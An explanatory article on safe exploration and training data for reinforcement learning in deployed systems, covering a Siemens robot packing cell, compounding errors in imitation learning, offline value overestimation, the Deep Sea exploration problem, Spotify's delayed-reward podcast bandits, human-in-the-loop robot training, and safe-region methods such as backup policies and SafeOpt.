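# Safe exploration and training data for reinforcement learning in deployed systems

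## What a learning system in use must solve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a score for what follows. In a video game or a simulator, a bad trial uses up little more than computing time. On a robot, a car or a cooling plant, every trial takes real time, and some trials break equipment or injure people. Safe exploration is the study of how a system can try unfamiliar actions while keeping harm below a stated limit as it learns. A system that cannot experiment freely also has to learn from records, people or simulations, and each of these leaves gaps in its training data.

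A packing cell in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, shows the difficulties on a small scale. One robot arm takes a transparent bag containing a manual and a connector cable from a bin of similar bags and tucks it into the free space in a cardboard box that already holds the product. A second arm pushes down whatever sticks out so that the box can close flat. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained a policy for this job. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The team started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a robot policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into movements. They then trained it further on 2,535 episodes recorded in the factory,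 about ten hours of people steering the arms by remote control. After roughly two weeks on site, the policy's success rate was still lower than the team had hoped.

The Siemens policy only copied people. If it were to keep improving by reinforcement learning while packing real boxes, it would need a new source of data, since each episode recorded so far has needed an operator. It would also have to learn which early actions lead to success later, because a grasp at a poor angle causes no visible problem until several seconds afterward, when the bag won't go into the box. Trying a new grasp may drive the gripper into the wall of the bin, so the robot would need a way to learn without such trials. Finally, if it came to pack 999 of every 1,000 boxes correctly, it would need a way to keep learning with so few failures.

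### States, rewards and values

The standard vocabulary is small. The *state* s is the situation at a given step: where the arms, the bag and the box are. Cameras reveal only part of it, since a cable can lie hidden under the manual. The *action* a is the next movement. The *reward* r is the score received at each step, for instance 1 when the box closes flat and 0 otherwise, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a success soon counts for more than a success later. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definitions of the quantities built on these:

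- V(s), the *value* of a state, is the return to expect from s onwards if the policy carries on from there.
- Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action, or how much better it is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state.

Suppose a policy reaching into the bin goes on to pack the bag correctly 80% of the time, so V = 0.8 at that point. If a grasp on the empty edge of the bag leads to success 90% of the time, its advantage is +0.1. A grasp that catches the cable and succeeds 30% of the time has an advantage of −0.5. The system can then discourage the bad grasp at the moment of grasping, although the reward arrives only when the box closes or fails to close.

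A value function estimates these quantities, and the system has to learn it from experience. The common method is to move Q(s, a) toward the reward at this step plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Over many updates, a failed insertion lowers the estimates for earlier steps, one step at a time, back to the grasp that caused it.

None of this works for actions the system never takes. *Exploration* means taking actions to learn from their results, not only for their expected reward, and it usually lowers performance in the short term. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. A controller facing an unfamiliar system has to steer it and experiment on it at the same time, and the experiments interfere with the steering.

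### Before release and in use

A developer who trains a policy before release can let it fail thousands of times in a laboratory or a simulator, where nobody outside sees the failures, then freeze it and ship the result. A policy that learns in live use gathers experience while doing its work, so a customer receives the outcome of each experiment. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, therefore ask for guarantees on the robot's behaviour during learning as well as on the finished policy.

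A system can learn in use without changing its policy after every trial. The company Ultra runs robots that pack online orders in customers' warehouses, with remote staff who step in when the policy runs into trouble. In a post by its model supplier, Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra reports one full shift at 96.4% autonomy and says the interventions keep producing data for the next version of the model. The old version keeps packing orders until the new one is ready.

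*On-policy* data come from the current policy, and *off-policy* data come from any other source, such as people, older versions of the policy or scripts. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the extreme case, in which the system learns from a fixed set of recordings and makes no new trials. The larger the share of off-policy data, the greater the risk of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use.

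### Where the experience comes from

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations: people perform the task, often by steering the robot | Competent behaviour from the start | Cheap volume; the situations that follow the policy's own mistakes |
| Operating logs: records of normal running | Large amounts of real data at no added risk | Actions that the operators never took |
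| Autonomous trials: the policy acts alone | The real consequences of the policy's own choices | Protection against harm; an example of what to do instead |
| Interventions: a person takes control from the policy | Correct actions in the situations where the policy goes wrong | What would have happened without the takeover; mistakes the person overlooks |
| Simulation | Harmless failures, and rare events on demand | Exact physics; people who behave like people |
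| User feedback: users accept, reject or ignore what the system offers | A verdict from the people the system serves | Reasons; any verdict on options the system did not offer |

The language model GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, mostly material that already existed on the internet. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no comparable public stock of robot data exists, so people have to make it. Steering a robot by remote control yields data that match the robot's real range of movement, but each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and Potter believes that only a fraction of the recordings ends up being useful.

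The operator's limits also limit the policy. A person packing the Siemens box would shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit. Zhu and colleagues dropped both moves because operators could not perform them consistently through the controls, and shaking also required memory, which the policy lacked. They let gravity settle the bag instead.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded 242 recovery episodes, showing what to do after a failed grasp or when two bags came up together. Operators first steered the robot into each failure by hand. The researchers concede that these staged failures may differ from the ones the policy gets into by itself. They recommend letting the policy run until it fails and taking over at that point, as Ultra's remote staff already do.

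### Why copying an expert lets errors compound

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy recorded expert actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, learns to predict the expert's next action from the current image. Ordinary prediction methods like this assume that the cases met in use resemble those in training. This assumption fails for a robot, because its actions change what it sees next. If the gripper lands a centimetre off, the bag hangs at an angle that never appeared in the demonstrations. Each later prediction is then likely to be worse than the last.

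*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how mistakes can compound when a policy imitates an expert. Suppose the policy has probability ε of making a mistake at each step of a T-step task, measured in states the expert visits. The first mistake can come at any step, and the policy may then fail to recover and get up to T further steps wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can reach about T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is as many as 10 mistakes per task, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

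The proposed remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), runs the learner's own policy and has the expert label each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The next policy trains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, instead of T², as long as the expert could recover from any single wrong action with few further mistakes.

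Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth of error with task length is partly a product of the training method. If cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving low probability to the expert's action, error grows only linearly for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. This result requires a single network that acts at every step and can represent the expert's policy. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies did not perform worse on longer tasks, relative to the reward available.

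In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reply that robots choose angles and forces that can take any value, rather than moves from a short list. An imitator will never match the expert's values exactly, so it cannot achieve the closeness that the linear result requires. They prove that, for continuous actions, a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two physical systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations alone. A policy that imitates the expert closely enough in both will destabilise one of them.

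This is a worst case, and the same work describes three remedies: action chunking, in which the policy executes several movements before using a new observation; a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise; and demonstrations that cover a wide spread of states. In its simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain cloning, and chunking reduced the drift further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and deliberately varied demonstrations as remedies, and traces the compounding problem back to Pomerleau's 1988 work, at the start of imitation learning.

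Compounding is therefore not inevitable, though people who build robots keep running into it. According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), demonstrations alone readily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but very rarely one that succeeds every time. The company had reason to stress this point because it was presenting its own method for going beyond imitation, but the disappointing results at Siemens are consistent with the claim.

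### Why records mislead about untried actions

Reinforcement learning can in principle do better than the people in its records, because it looks for the actions with the highest value rather than repeating the most common ones. This search is harder offline, where the system learns only from existing records. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened if the system had acted differently from anything in the records. If the records contain no good actions, the method cannot discover them. The value function is a less obvious source of failure.

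To update Q for a recorded grasp, a typical algorithm adds the reward to the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. The possible actions include some that appear nowhere in the data, and the network's estimates for these are guesses. Suppose ten untried movements are each worth 0.5 and the guesses are off by up to 0.3 in either direction. The algorithm picks the highest guess, perhaps 0.75, and uses it to update the estimate for the previous step, which spreads the error to earlier steps. A robot in operation would try the overrated movement, fail, and correct the estimate, but this can't happen when the algorithm learns only from a fixed set of records. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) calls the result "gross value overestimation", with policies that exploit value that does not exist.

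*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) called the underlying fault extrapolation error and kept the policy close to actions that resemble the data. Other methods deliberately lower the estimated value of anything unfamiliar. Choi and Xu point out in *RankQ* (2026) that this pessimism ties the policy to the recorded behaviour, which limits later improvement if that behaviour was mediocre. They instead train the value function to rank actions against one another. When they fine-tuned a VLA on little data, its average success rate in simulation was 38.2 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. Extrapolation error remains a problem in the newest robot models. *OVOGO* (November 2026) keeps the policy's untested actions out of its value updates because errors about them would spread and the policy would then exploit those errors.

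### Keeping the trials safe

Neither copying nor past records can show a system what untried actions would do, so it has to try them to find out. Common exploration rules don't account for danger. Epsilon-greedy, one of the simplest, occasionally takes a random action, which is harmless in an Atari game but dangerous when flying a helicopter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, put safe exploration on the AI safety agenda, while acknowledging a sizeable older literature. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* as an attempt to ground a largely speculative debate in machine-learning research.

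A fixed override is often enough, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This is a simple *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that hard-coded rules work well where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. A power grid can fail in too many ways for its designers to list them all.

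The protection a method offers depends on what "below a stated limit" means, and Brunke and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint. A hard constraint holds at every step, so the gripper never touches the wall of the bin. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. A soft constraint only discourages violations, through either a penalty in the score or a cap on the average harm per episode, as in constrained decision processes. Even a hard constraint depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, so a guarantee computed for a bag of a certain weight no longer applies if someone puts a heavier cable in it.

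### Why competence thins the data

As a policy improves, it produces fewer failures to learn from. A policy that fails once in 100,000 trials needs, on average, 1,000 times as many trials to produce a failure as one that fails once in 100. In 10,000 trials, it has a 90% chance of producing no failures. Successes also provide less information, because when nearly every episode earns the full reward, nearly every action looks about as good as the average and the advantages shrink towards zero. A finer score helps somewhat. It can distinguish successes by speed, and Zhu and colleagues recommend recording progress and success on sub-tasks, which would bring near misses into the data.

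Rarity makes it hard even to know how good the policy is. Suppose it completes N independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. The largest p still compatible with the run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/N.

By the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The Siemens team tested its policy on bins of 30 bags. If the robot had emptied one bin without an error, its failure rate could still have been as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At the pace of the Siemens demonstrations, about 14 seconds each, one cell would need about 49 days of round-the-clock packing to complete them.

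A large fleet accumulates trials faster. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which unload boxes from trailers and containers, handle about 800,000 boxes a week worldwide, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Counting each box as a trial, the fleet would complete 300,000 trials in less than three days, and a hypothetical failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce about eight failures a week.

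Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the policy stays the same throughout. Thirty bags in one bin share lighting and camera position, so thirty clean picks from it are weaker evidence than thirty clean picks spread over a month. Each time the engineers install an improved policy, the count of clean trials restarts from zero.

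## Exploring when the payoff comes late: a toy problem, podcast recommendations and robot assembly

While a competent policy runs short of failures to learn from, a policy that is just starting on a hard task can have no successes to learn from. If the only reward comes at the end of a long series of choices, the policy learns almost nothing by trial and error until it happens to get the whole series right.

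### The Deep Sea problem

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a small game called Deep Sea. A diver starts in the top left corner of a square grid with N rows. Each move takes the diver one row down and one column to the left or right, so an episode lasts N moves. A chest sits in the bottom right corner, and the diver can open it only by moving right every time. It holds either treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth −1, with equal probability. Each move to the right along this path subtracts 0.01/N from the reward, so the whole path subtracts 0.01. The diver has two buttons, and which one moves the diver right varies from cell to cell, so the diver has to press one in each cell to find out.

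With 20 rows, a diver who presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million, so the first success takes about a million episodes on average. With 50 rows, it would take about 10^15 episodes.

Paying attention to the reward makes things worse. Before anyone has opened the chest, its expected value is zero, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out. Moving towards it slightly reduces the reward, so a diver who maximises expected reward goes left and never finds out what the chest holds. Epsilon-greedy exploration hardly helps. If 10% of moves are random, half of those go right, so the diver has a 5% chance of moving right in any cell where they know the buttons. The chance of moving right 20 times in a row is about one in 10^26.

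A more careful method might give the diver credit for learning something new, but this also fails if the credit covers only what the next move will reveal. Once the diver knows the buttons in the first cell, pressing "right" there costs money and teaches the diver nothing immediately. The move is worthwhile because it leads to cells where the diver can still learn something. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for methods that take these later opportunities into account.

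### Committing to one hypothesis

One way to explore deeply is through *optimism*, which means acting as if the best outcome the evidence still allows were true. An optimistic diver assumes that the chest holds treasure and goes right wherever the correct button is known. In a new cell the diver has to guess. A wrong guess ends the attempt but reveals the right button, so every episode adds at least one cell to the known path. The diver reaches the chest within N episodes, and in about half that many on average. With 20 rows, the average is 10 or 11 episodes instead of a million.

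Optimism is hard to compute in large problems because it requires finding the best outcome that the data still allow. *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, replaces this search with a random draw. The system keeps a probability distribution over the value of each option, called a posterior once it is updated with data. It draws one value per option and picks the option with the highest draw. An option that is almost certainly bad is rarely picked, but an untried option has a wide distribution, so it is picked often enough to be tested.

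In Deep Sea, the diver draws a complete hypothesis about the game before each episode and acts on it until the episode ends. About half of these hypotheses include treasure, and in those episodes the diver behaves like the optimist. Learning therefore takes at most about 2N episodes on average for a game with N rows, or 40 episodes for 20 rows.

The method depends on keeping the same hypothesis for the whole episode. Each draw favours treasure half the time, so a diver who drew a new hypothesis before every move would go right with probability 1/2 at each step and reach the chest with probability 1/2^20, the same as by moving at random. With a single draw for all 20 moves, the probability of reaching the chest is 1/2. Osband and colleagues point out that an algorithm from 1998 already drew random value functions, but it drew new ones at every step and so lacked deep exploration.

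A real task has too many possible versions for a system to keep an exact belief about all of them. *Randomised value functions* approximate the draw by disturbing the data:

1. Before an episode, take the recorded steps and add random noise to their rewards.
2. Fit a value function to the noisy records, working back from the end of the episode to its start.
3. Act on this value function for the whole episode, always taking the action it rates highest.
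4. Add the new steps to the records, then draw fresh noise.

The noise averages out where there are many records, so it barely changes those estimates, but it can shift estimates based on few records a lot. In cells with no records, a randomly drawn starting guess varies the estimates instead. Some draws therefore make the distant chest look valuable, and the backward fitting carries that value back to the first cell, where it can outweigh the penalty for going right. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) makes favourable draws more likely by repeating the noisy fit several times and keeping the highest estimate.

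For tasks small enough to list every state in a table, Osband and colleagues prove a limit on the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the regret averaged over a range of possible tasks grows no faster than H√(SAHL), where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and L the number of episodes. The average loss per episode becomes small once L is well above H³SA. In Deep Sea this is roughly 2N⁵ episodes, which is much looser than the 2N from the direct argument but still polynomial, while the time random choice needs doubles with every added row.

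Every successful strategy requires opening the chest to find out what it holds, and half the time it holds the bomb. That is tolerable if the penalty for the bomb is one point, once. It is also tolerable for a recommender system, where a bad guess wastes some space on a listener's screen.

### Two months of waiting at Spotify

When Spotify recommends a newly released podcast, it makes only one choice but has to wait two months to see whether the listener still returns to the show. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a *bandit problem*, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which one choice doesn't change the situation for the next. The action is the show to recommend, and the reward is the number of days, out of the 59 after the first listen, on which the listener plays it again. Shows differ a good deal on this measure. The median show averaged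 3.4 active days per listener, and a quarter averaged more than 4.6.

A system that waits for the full reward learns nothing about a new show for two months. It could learn faster from the next day's listening, but it may then learn the wrong thing. The proposed solution treats each day of listening as partial evidence about the final total, and uses older shows to learn how strong that evidence is.

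With only one early signal, the update looks like this:

expected total = usual total + C / (σ² + v/n) × (early listening − usual early listening)

C is the covariance, across older shows, between early listening and the final total. It is large if shows that start strongly also tend to finish strongly. σ² is how much early listening varies between shows, v is how much it varies between listeners to the same show, and n is the number of listeners observed.

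Suppose shows usually get 0.8 return days in the first week and 4 days overall, with C = 0.24, σ² = 0.04 and v = 1. A new show averages 1.0 return days in its first week. If that average comes from 100 listeners, the multiplier is 0.24/0.05 = 4.8 and the expected total rises to about 5.0 days. If it comes from 10 listeners, the multiplier is only 1.7 and the expected total rises to about 4.3 days, because such a small sample may include a few unusually keen listeners by chance.

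The real system does this with a separate signal for each of the 59 days, using matrices instead of the single numbers. It also calculates how uncertain each estimate remains, which Thompson sampling needs for its draws. The researchers fitted the pattern on 200 shows released in late 2021 and tested it on 200 released in early 2022, using a total of 8.77 million listening histories. Given enough listeners, the first eight days accounted for half of the variation between shows in long-term engagement, and the first month for 95%.

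They then simulated 180 days of recommendations from the recorded histories and compared four versions of the algorithm, which all used Thompson sampling and differed only in their feedback. One version received each day's listening as it came in. Another waited for the full reward, so it chose almost blindly for the first 60 days. A third used only whether the listener returned on the second day. The fourth was an unrealistic ideal that received all 59 days of listening immediately. The version with daily updates came closest to the ideal.

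Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, added a proof and a live test. The proof multiplies the regret limit for an algorithm that ignores early signals by a factor that depends on how much those signals reveal, and equals one if they reveal nothing. Under the model's bell-curve assumptions, this factor is the uncertainty about a show that remains after seeing the early signals, divided by the uncertainty without them. If first-week listening halves the standard deviation of the estimate, the limit on regret also halves.

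The live test ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. It changed the order of podcasts on one home-page shelf, where each show's score was the chance that a user would try it multiplied by the expected number of active days afterwards. The control group's system estimated the active days only from listeners who had found the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default. The other group's system used the daily updates. Both recommended recent shows about equally often, but with daily updates each appearance of a recent show led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, active days per appearance rose by 7%, although slightly fewer appearances led someone to try a show. Spotify has since put the method into production.

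The live system ranked shows by their average estimate and left out the random draws of Thompson sampling, because deliberate exploration was not a priority for the teams running the test. The result is therefore strong evidence for predicting late rewards from early ones, but it provides little evidence about exploration. Spotify could partly do without deliberate exploration because listeners also find new shows through search and elsewhere in the app, and the system learns from those discoveries.

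### When the early signal misleads

In the 2023 simulations, the version that used second-day listening kept pace with the version that used daily updates for about a month, then stopped improving. By then it recommended little besides a few shows that did well on day two but were not the best over two months. A podcast with weekly episodes, for example, might bring almost nobody back the next day and still keep its audience for a year. More data could not correct the problem, because each new listener only made its estimates of second-day returns more precise.

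The daily updates avoid this problem because data from later days eventually corrects the estimate. How well they work in the meantime depends on what the system learned from older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted pattern with an uninformative one, the algorithm did about as badly as the version that waited for the full reward. They give no guarantee about when past data will yield an accurate pattern. If listening habits change or a new kind of show appears, the algorithm could assign high confidence to wrong estimates in the first weeks.

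Such an error can also last, because a show that looks weak in its first week gets fewer recommendations, and so fewer listeners whose behavior could correct the estimate. Thompson sampling would still occasionally recommend a show whose value was uncertain. The system in the live test ranked shows by the average alone, so listeners had to find an undervalued show some other way.

### Robot assembly with a reward only for success

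A robot pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard has no early signal of success like a podcast's first-week listening figures. Its only feedback is whether the card is in the slot, and an arm moving at random will almost never put it there. An engineer could award points for getting closer, but designing such scores takes time for each task, and for some tasks nobody knows how to do it.

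*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the all-or-nothing reward and has a person help the robot earn it. The system, HIL-SERL, first needs a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. Training it takes about 200 images of the completed task and 1,000 of the task incomplete. An operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise. When it gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, corrects the movement and hands control back. A controller limits contact forces so that the policy can try random movements without breaking the parts.

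The system keeps two stores of data. One holds demonstrations and corrections, and the other holds the robot's own experience plus a second copy of the corrections. Each training step draws equally from both, so a few dozen human recordings continue to influence training as the robot's own data grows.

This works because the learning is off-policy, so the policy can learn from a person's corrections just as it learns from the robot's own moves. The policy doesn't have to copy the person. Discounting gives a clumsy correction that succeeds slowly a lower value than a quicker route, so the policy can drop the correction once it finds something better. The operator has to keep corrections short, because long takeovers that end in success make the value function overestimate the situations that led to them, which can destabilise training.

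Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training on the real robot, but threading a timing belt over its pulleys took six. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task, from inserting the memory card to knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Policies that imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, most of them after the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of correction. The reinforcement learning policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for the imitation policies. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers varied the scenes only a little.

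When trained without human demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 100% of the time at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at fitting a car dashboard panel. The dashboard task requires two arms to line up several pins at once, and recordings of people doing it well don't show how to recover when a pin jams.

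HIL-SERL has since become a standard baseline, for instance in *ReF-HIL* (2026). *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several later systems that fine-tune VLAs through reinforcement learning with human corrections. A reward given only for success is just as hard to find by chance in that setting.

### One demonstration in place of a supervisor

HIL-SERL needs someone watching with a hand on the mouse for the whole of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at when operators stepped in and wrote rules to do the same. Their system, AutoSERL, treats a single recorded demonstration as a path through space and applies three rules:

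- **Steering back.** A window slides along the recorded path as the episode proceeds. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, a motion planner brings it back, unless that point lies behind the gripper.
- **Getting unstuck.** If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target, the robot backs off to a safe point and replays the stretch of the recording that makes contact.
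- **Switching off.** Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than 10 of these interventions, they stop for good.

The tests covered six tasks that involve close contact, such as inserting a plug or hanging a spoon on a hook. The table compares AutoSERL with HIL-SERL and with SERL, an earlier version that uses demonstrations but no corrections. HIL-SERL and SERL both started with 20 demonstrations.

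| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to reach 50 out of 50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to reach 50 out of 50 | SERL, successes after AutoSERL's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 | 20 out of 50 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 | 0 out of 50 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 out of 50 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 out of 50 |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 out of 50 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 out of 50 |

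The title somewhat overstates what AutoSERL does. It removes the constant steering, which is the most tiring part of the job, but a person still marks each episode as a success or a failure, chooses the two recovery points on the path and sets the thresholds. In these comparisons every episode started from the same position, which suits a method built around one fixed path. The researchers varied the starting position by up to 3 cm in a separate plug test, where AutoSERL again beat SERL, but they left the interventions on throughout that training. They also expect the recovery rule to fall short on tasks that can go wrong in many different ways, since one recording contains only one way to recover.

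### Do demonstrations remove the exploration problem?

In Deep Sea, one recording of a dive that ends in treasure shows which button to press in all 20 cells, which cuts the number of episodes needed from a million to one. But a recording by someone who went left to save 0.01 gives no information about the chest. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines expert recordings with randomised value functions on a Deep Sea grid with 10 rows, and notes that the recordings carry little information when there are few of them and the expert is careless.

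Even good demonstrations can leave a robot unable to discover actions it needs. A common method is to clone the demonstrations and then improve the clone by reinforcement learning, using whatever actions it happens to try. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. Suppose that in some awkward position an expert lets go and grasps again 5% of the time, and that this is the only way to succeed from there. Twenty recordings of that position have a 36% chance of containing no regrasp. A clone that matches the recorded frequencies then gives regrasping a probability of zero, so it never tries the move and further practice can't reveal that it works. The paper proves that such cases exist whenever there are too few demonstrations, and that running the clone for longer doesn't help.

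Their remedy is related to Thompson sampling. The policy samples from everything the expert might plausibly do given the recordings, rather than copying the recorded frequencies. If there are two possible actions, with no initial preference between them, and all 20 recordings show the same one, the other still gets an average probability of 1 in 22. The policy stays close to the demonstrations where they are plentiful and explores more where they are scarce. In simulation and on real robots, these policies performed no worse than ordinary clones at the start, and reinforcement learning improved them more.

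The robot experiments support the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues also tested three methods that tie the policy more closely to demonstrations, each with 200 demonstrations. One, which penalises departures from the demonstrated actions, had a success rate of 8% on the memory card and 18% on the dashboard. Another, which learns small adjustments to a cloned policy, scored 0% on both but 97% at flipping the object. HIL-SERL reached 100% on all three tasks with about a tenth as many demonstrations, plus corrections on the memory card and the dashboard.

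AutoSERL shows both effects within a single training run. Early on, the recorded path leads the robot to a reward it would otherwise miss. When Liu and colleagues kept the steering on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, as the policy came to rely on the corrections. With the steering off, a robot given a deliberately poor 99-step demonstration of the plug task learned to finish in 54 steps.

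Keeping the arm close to the recorded path also helps keep the robot safe. The person who recorded the path avoided obstacles, so an arm held within 2 cm of it avoids them too. Once the steering stops, the robot can find the 54-step route. AutoSERL has no rule to keep that route away from the obstacles, apart from fixed limits on how far the arm can travel.

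## Staying inside a region known to be safe: tuning a flying quadrotor

AutoSERL had to give up the protection of its recorded path to improve on the recording. Another approach is to keep the protected region and enlarge it. The system starts in a small region known to be safe, runs trials inside it, and uses the results to work out which nearby behaviour is also safe.

### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), by researchers at Siemens, gave an early definition of the problem. It calls a transition between states *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold chosen to represent damage to the plant. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. It is *critical* if a policy can still guarantee avoiding one, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical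 state. All other states are safe.

Their test problem, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, shows why it isn't enough to look at the current reward. More fuel gives more power but also strengthens a vibration in the combustion chamber, called "humming". At each step the humming is roughly its previous level times twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. Suppose fuel is at 0.75 and humming at 4. Failure is then unavoidable, even though the reward is about 1.7, far above the fatal threshold of −1 and better than the 1.17 that the best policy earns on average. Fuel can change by only 0.05 per step, so even if the controller cuts it every time, the humming climbs to 5.6, 7.3 and 8.7, and the third step is fatal.

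Hans and colleagues therefore add two components to the learner. Before each action, a *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the system took that action and then handed control to a backup policy. The *backup policy* leads the system back to a familiar, safe state. It needn't be good at the task, and in a plant that already runs, the existing controller may be good enough. In the simulation, the backup policy raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowered it above that.

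With this backup policy, and with one learned from 324 recorded steps, the system explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition and collected enough data to learn an optimal policy. The learned backup was less safe than it could have been, so the safety function ruled out actions earlier than necessary and the system explored a smaller area. The researchers left open how to measure the safety function's error, which is a serious gap because its estimates matter most for actions the system has never tried.

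### Certifying a setting before testing it

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that deals with that error in a simpler problem. As in Spotify's bandit problem, one choice does not change the situation for the next. The system picks a setting, such as a controller's gain (how strongly it reacts to a deviation from its target), tests it and receives a noisy score. The true performance of every setting it tests must stay above a threshold h.

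SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown curve from a few noisy measurements. For each setting, the method gives a best estimate of performance and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near measured settings and grows further away, because the method assumes that the closer two settings are, the more similarly they perform. The user chooses how fast this similarity fades with distance. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimate gives an upper bound on performance, and subtracting it gives a lower bound.

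The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting known to be safe.
2. Compute the lower bound l(x) and upper bound u(x) for each setting x.
3. Certify every setting x′ for which some certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h. Here L is a smoothness bound, the most that performance can change per unit of distance.
4. Among the certified settings, find those that may be the best (their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound) and those that may enlarge the certified set (a score at their upper bound would certify something new).
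5. Test whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, update the estimates and repeat from step 2.

Suppose L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If performance at gain 1.0 is at least 0.8, it can fall by at most 0.3 within a distance of 0.3, so SafeOpt certifies all gains from 0.7 to 1.3. It then tests 1.3 and finds a lower bound of 0.7. The margin of 0.2 extends the certified set to 1.5. The steps get shorter as performance approaches the threshold, so a lower bound of 0.55 at 1.5 would extend the set only to 1.55.

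Step 4 keeps the algorithm from settling on a gain too early. Suppose that before the test at 1.5, the upper bound there is 0.75. This gain cannot be the best, since gain 1.0 achieves at least 0.8. But if its performance were 0.75, SafeOpt could certify gains up to 1.75, and one of those might beat everything found so far. A cautious version of ordinary optimisation, which tests only the certified setting with the highest upper bound, would not test 1.5. Sui and colleagues found that such a version sometimes got stuck at a local optimum on simulated functions because it passed over poor settings at the edge of the safe region.

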